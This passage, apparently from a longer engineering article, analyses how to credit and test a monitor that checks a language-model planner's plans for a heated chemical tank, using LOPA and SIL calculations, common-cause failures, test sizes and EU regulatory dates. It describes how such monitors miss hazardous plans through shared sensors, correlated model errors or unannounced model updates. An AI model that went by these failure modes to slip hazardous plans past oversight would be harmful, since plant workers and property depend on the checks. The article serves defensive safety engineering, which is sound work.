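| 100% (no monitor) | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 190 years | Fails 1 time in 5,300 (SIL 3) |
| 10% | 1 in 19 years | 1 in 1,900 years | Fails 1 time in 530 (SIL 2) |
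| 1.9% | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years | Fails 1 time in 100 (SIL 1) |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, the standard's scale for how reliable a safety function must be. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. In this example, the monitor lowers the required level from SIL 3 to SIL 2, but the plant would still have to improve its existing SIL 1 function.

A protection layer can be worth having even when the credit it gets for reducing risk is capped, as Marszal's example of a fired heater shows. The heater warms a liquid that flows through tubes in the flame. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety system prevents this by cutting off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time and can spoil the product. Many plants therefore let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first, and delay the full shutdown. This layer is credited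 with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, but it also prevents some costly shutdowns. A monitor could also prevent shutdowns by blocking plans that would trigger them.

The standard also limits one control system to two roles in the same accident scenario. In the heater example, one system could have three, because a failed flow controller can start the scenario, and the temperature alarm and minimum-flame function may run on the same system. If the tank's planner, monitor and low-level alarm all run on the basic control system, the plant probably can't take credit for both the monitor and the alarm.

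A plant can't avoid this calculation by assuming a near-perfect planner, because another clause, which Kenexis discusses, limits how low a failure rate engineers may assume for the control system as a cause of accidents. According to Kenexis, the second edition of IEC 61511 also gives special attention to scenarios that need a risk reduction of 10,000 or more from instrumented layers. The tank needs about 5,300, so a planner that made twice as many hazardous proposals would raise the requirement above 10,000. A smaller heater or a tank that can't form a flammable mixture may then be a better investment than another layer of software.

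### When demands become frequent

The LOPA formula works only if the safety function is rarely needed. Its failure probability comes from the chance that it has broken without anyone noticing. If dangerous faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and the plant tests the function at intervals of $T$, an undetected fault lasts for half an interval on average, which gives

$$s \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

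With one dangerous fault in 50 years and a test every year, $s$ is 0.01, as in the tank example. Now let demands arrive at random at a rate $D$. A fault causes a fire only if a demand comes before the next test, so the frequency of fires is

$$F = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right).$$

For small $D$ this is almost exactly $D \cdot s$, the LOPA result. For large $D$ it approaches $\lambda$, because a demand almost always occurs between a fault and the next test.

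| Demands a year | Fires according to LOPA | Fires according to the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 140 years |
| 10 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 56 years |
| 100 | 1 a year | 1 in 51 years |

Simple multiplication is too pessimistic for frequent demands, but it also suggests the wrong remedies. Going from 100 demands a year to ten, which would take a monitor ten times as good, barely reduces the number of fires. Testing the safety function twice as often hardly helps either. What matters is how often the function breaks, so the standard uses a second scale when demands come more than once a year:

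| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure per demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The tank would reach this range if one plan in 10,000 were hazardous, or 53 plans a year. A monitor with a 10% miss rate would pass about five of them to the safety function. To keep fires to one in 10,000 years, the function could have at most about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures an hour, which requires SIL 3. A poor planner can thus raise the standard that the safety equipment must meet.

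### Shared sensors and shared models

Multiplying $m$ by $s$ also assumes that the two layers fail independently. Suppose the planner, the monitor and the safety function all rely on the same level gauge, and it sticks at 80% while the tank empties. Because of the false reading, the planner proposes heating the empty tank, the monitor allows it, and the safety function doesn't cut the power.

Let $c$ be the share of hazardous plans in which a common cause defeats both layers. The probability that both fail is then

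$$c + (1-c)\,m\,s.$$

With $m$ at 1.9% and $s$ at 1%, even a small $c$ overwhelms the product:

| Hazardous plans with a common cause | Fires |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,600 years |
| 1% | 1 in 190 years |

At 1%, the tank is about as likely to burn as with no monitor. A share of 1% is plausible, because false readings make planners propose hazardous actions. The gauge may be wrong on only one day in 1,000, but hazardous plans will cluster on that day. Marszal makes the same point about ordinary controllers: if a sensor's failure starts the accident, a layer that relies on that sensor should get no credit.

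The tank needs a separate level switch, preferably one that works on a different principle from the gauge. Other common causes are harder to spot. The monitor and the safety function may both depend on a hazard study that overlooked the acetone vapour, or the same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly. If the monitor relies on a second language model, the correlated errors described earlier are another common cause.

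Duplicating the monitor protects against only some failures. The robot safety system by Huang and colleagues runs on two computers with the same type of chip, which monitor each other and can take over if one fails. They describe it as a practical path towards a recognised level of machine safety, not as certified equipment. Their design assumes a single fault at a time, but two monitors with the same wrong rule would fail together. For similar reasons, Marszal does not accept a control system's standby unit as true redundancy.

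### What a test without a single miss proves

To support a miss rate of 1.9%, engineers can give the monitor hazardous plans and count how many it accepts. If its true miss probability is $m$, it catches all of $n$ independent plans with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest value of $m$ that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

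$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

About 160 trials without a miss therefore support a limit of 1.9%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. The same rule works for false blocks if the trials use sound plans. If the monitor does make errors, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two, and the test has to be larger:

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
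|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (misses, tenfold credit) | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 1.9% (misses) | 160 | 250 | 330 |
| 0.1% (misses) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% (false blocks) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The plant can claim only a tenfold reduction, so 30 trials without a failure would be enough to support the claim statistically. The plant couldn't claim a larger reduction after passing 3,000 trials, but it would know much more about its monitor.

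A small test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. A monitor that misses 1% of hazardous plans is within the 1.9% limit but has only a 20% chance of completing 160 trials without a miss. A plant that expects a rate near 1% should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept. Adding trials until the result looks good would make the stated confidence meaningless. If engineers repair a rule after a miss, they need new plans for the next test, because the old ones can only show that the repair worked on those plans.

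Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If 160 trials consist of 16 dangerous situations, each described in ten ways, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on all ten versions, the test contains only 16 independent trials. A result with no misses then rules out only miss rates above 17%. The test plans must also resemble the planner's real mistakes, and the 20 prepared proposals in OperAItor were not chosen to do so.

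### Running the monitor without blocking

Before a monitor controls anything, engineers can connect it to live plant data and log whether it would block each plan. Operators run the tank as usual while the planner generates plans, but neither the planner nor the monitor can send commands. Engineers then review every rejected plan to decide whether it was sound.

At 480 plans a shift, 30,000 sound plans take about 62 shifts, or three weeks of continuous operation. A monitor that wrongly blocked one sound plan in 10,000 would make three false blocks on average over that period. If the monitor being tested makes none, the plant can be 95% confident that its false-block rate is below one in 10,000, provided the plans were independent.

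The cases in a trial of this kind usually aren't independent, partly because quiet shifts produce nearly identical plans. The planner may also repeat a proposal for half an hour while the operator deals with the problem differently, since its proposals never take effect. A single mistake by the monitor could then appear as 30 false blocks, or 30 easy verdicts on the same proposal could be counted as 30 separate tests. The plant should count each repeated proposal once and continue the trial until it has covered start-ups, recipe changes and some real faults.

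Live operation produces too few hazardous plans to measure how often the monitor misses them. At one every two years, collecting 160 would take about 300 years. Checking a random sample of accepted plans doesn't help much either, even for ordinary incoherence. If one plan in 1,000 is incoherent and the monitor misses 5% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 accepted plans to find one miss.

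### Planting faults

Engineers therefore have to produce dangerous plans on purpose. They can feed prepared plans to a copy of the monitor that is not connected to the controllers, or put faults into a simulated plant and let the planner make its own mistakes. The second method takes longer but gives more realistic errors. Vyas and colleagues have published two simulated plants, a mixing module and a stirred-tank reactor. Both have adjustable faults and let users connect their own monitors.

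Useful tests for the tank would include a stuck gauge, a leaking drain, a heater relay that fails to open, and a recipe that changes the liquid without changing the limits. The stuck gauge's false reading should reach both the planner and the monitor, because giving the monitor the true level would hide the most important common-cause failure, in which the same bad reading misleads both. Someone must then determine, without using the monitor's output, which plans were hazardous, and in a simulator they can do this from the true level.

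The planner's own rate of hazardous plans also needs evidence, since the calculation starts from a rate of one in a million. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a higher rate takes three million plans without a hazardous one, or 5.7 years of running. A hundred simulated tanks could produce that many plans in three weeks, but they would show only how the planner behaves in the simulated conditions.

A month of live running without a hazardous plan falls far short of this. Its 43,800 plans rule out only hazardous-plan rates above one in 14,600, so the planner could still produce up to 36 hazardous plans a year. Using that figure in the LOPA formula lowers the tolerable miss rate from 1.9% to 0.03%. A monitor with the capped 10% miss rate would pass up to 3.6 hazardous plans a year to the safety function, enough for the frequent-demand scale to apply. A plant without better evidence should design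 its safety system for a planner that produces 36 hazardous plans a year.

### Testing again after a model update

Updating the planner can invalidate these results even if the monitor is unchanged. The new version may propose hazardous actions more often, or make mistakes that the monitor rarely catches. If an update raised the share of hazardous plans from one in a million to one in 100,000, the tolerable miss rate would fall to 0.19%, and the plant would need about 1,600 clean trials instead of 160.

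Vyas and colleagues point out that providers sometimes change a cloud model without notice. They recommend locking the model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios after each update. A new version passes if the monitor accepts its proposals, even if they are worded differently. They also advise keeping the structured format of proposals stable, because they expect format errors to be more common than worse reasoning, and software can easily detect format errors.

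This procedure can test the planner but not the monitor, because a dangerous proposal that the monitor wrongly accepts would count as a success. A simulator or an engineer therefore also needs to judge the recorded scenarios. The plant should run each scenario several times, since the planner's answers vary, and add new scenarios regularly. If fifty different scenarios produce no failures, the plant can rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Such a test can catch a badly broken update, but it would almost certainly miss an increase from one hazardous plan in a million to one in 100,000.

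If the monitor includes a reviewer model, updating that model requires the same tests, including the false-block trial. Changing a rule or plant diagram requires less testing, because engineers can usually work out which verdicts the change affects and test only those.

### Standards still in progress

No finished standard explains how to turn such test results into credit for an AI monitor. The main published document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A plant with an AI planner above an ordinary safety instrumented system is an example of the last. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a plant could certify against.

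The requirements are supposed to come in ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, lists much the same three uses of AI and says the document is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards, not replace them. All three parts (requirements, guidance and examples) were still in progress in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), slides by the secretary of the international committee for industrial automation. The comment period on part 3 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*) had closed on 11 April. The third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, was also unfinished.

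Belliardi, speaking for himself rather than the committee, says that AI in manufacturing must still meet current standards. He says this is difficult because the probabilistic behaviour of AI agents makes risk hard to quantify, incidents may not be reproducible, and testing "is still in its infancy". For a planner, risk is hard to quantify because $h$ in the LOPA formula is unknown. A monitor with fixed rules avoids some of these difficulties because anyone can reproduce its results.

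### European law

European rules for AI safety components changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and moved machinery to a separate track. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
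| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by the Act's Annex I, and the deadline for equivalent machinery requirements |

Whether these duties affect a monitor depends first on what it is for. Under the new definition, a safety component is either intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. The European Union excludes from the first category systems that only optimise performance, automate work or assist users. A vendor might therefore describe a planner as an optimisation tool, but the second category may still cover it if its mistakes can start a fire. A monitor sold to prevent injuries falls more clearly under the definition, though it may not count as AI under the Act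 if it consists only of human-written rules.

The European Commission must add the AI requirements for machines to the Machinery Regulation itself, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. The regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply in the meantime. Social Europe's commentary *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific legal duties until the new requirements apply. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards before then, but the commentary argues that standards can't replace legal protection.

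From January 2027, safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" will always need an outside assessment, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG. The firm takes this to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The phrase seems narrower than that, and a manufacturer could argue that a model doesn't evolve if it stays fixed after training. This question doesn't arise for a monitor with fixed rules.

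Pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which are more typical of a chemical plant than machines are, remain directly under the AI Act, and the 2028 date applies to them. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A monitor that contains a language model may not stay exempt for long, because replacing the model could count as a significant change. The provider would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment.
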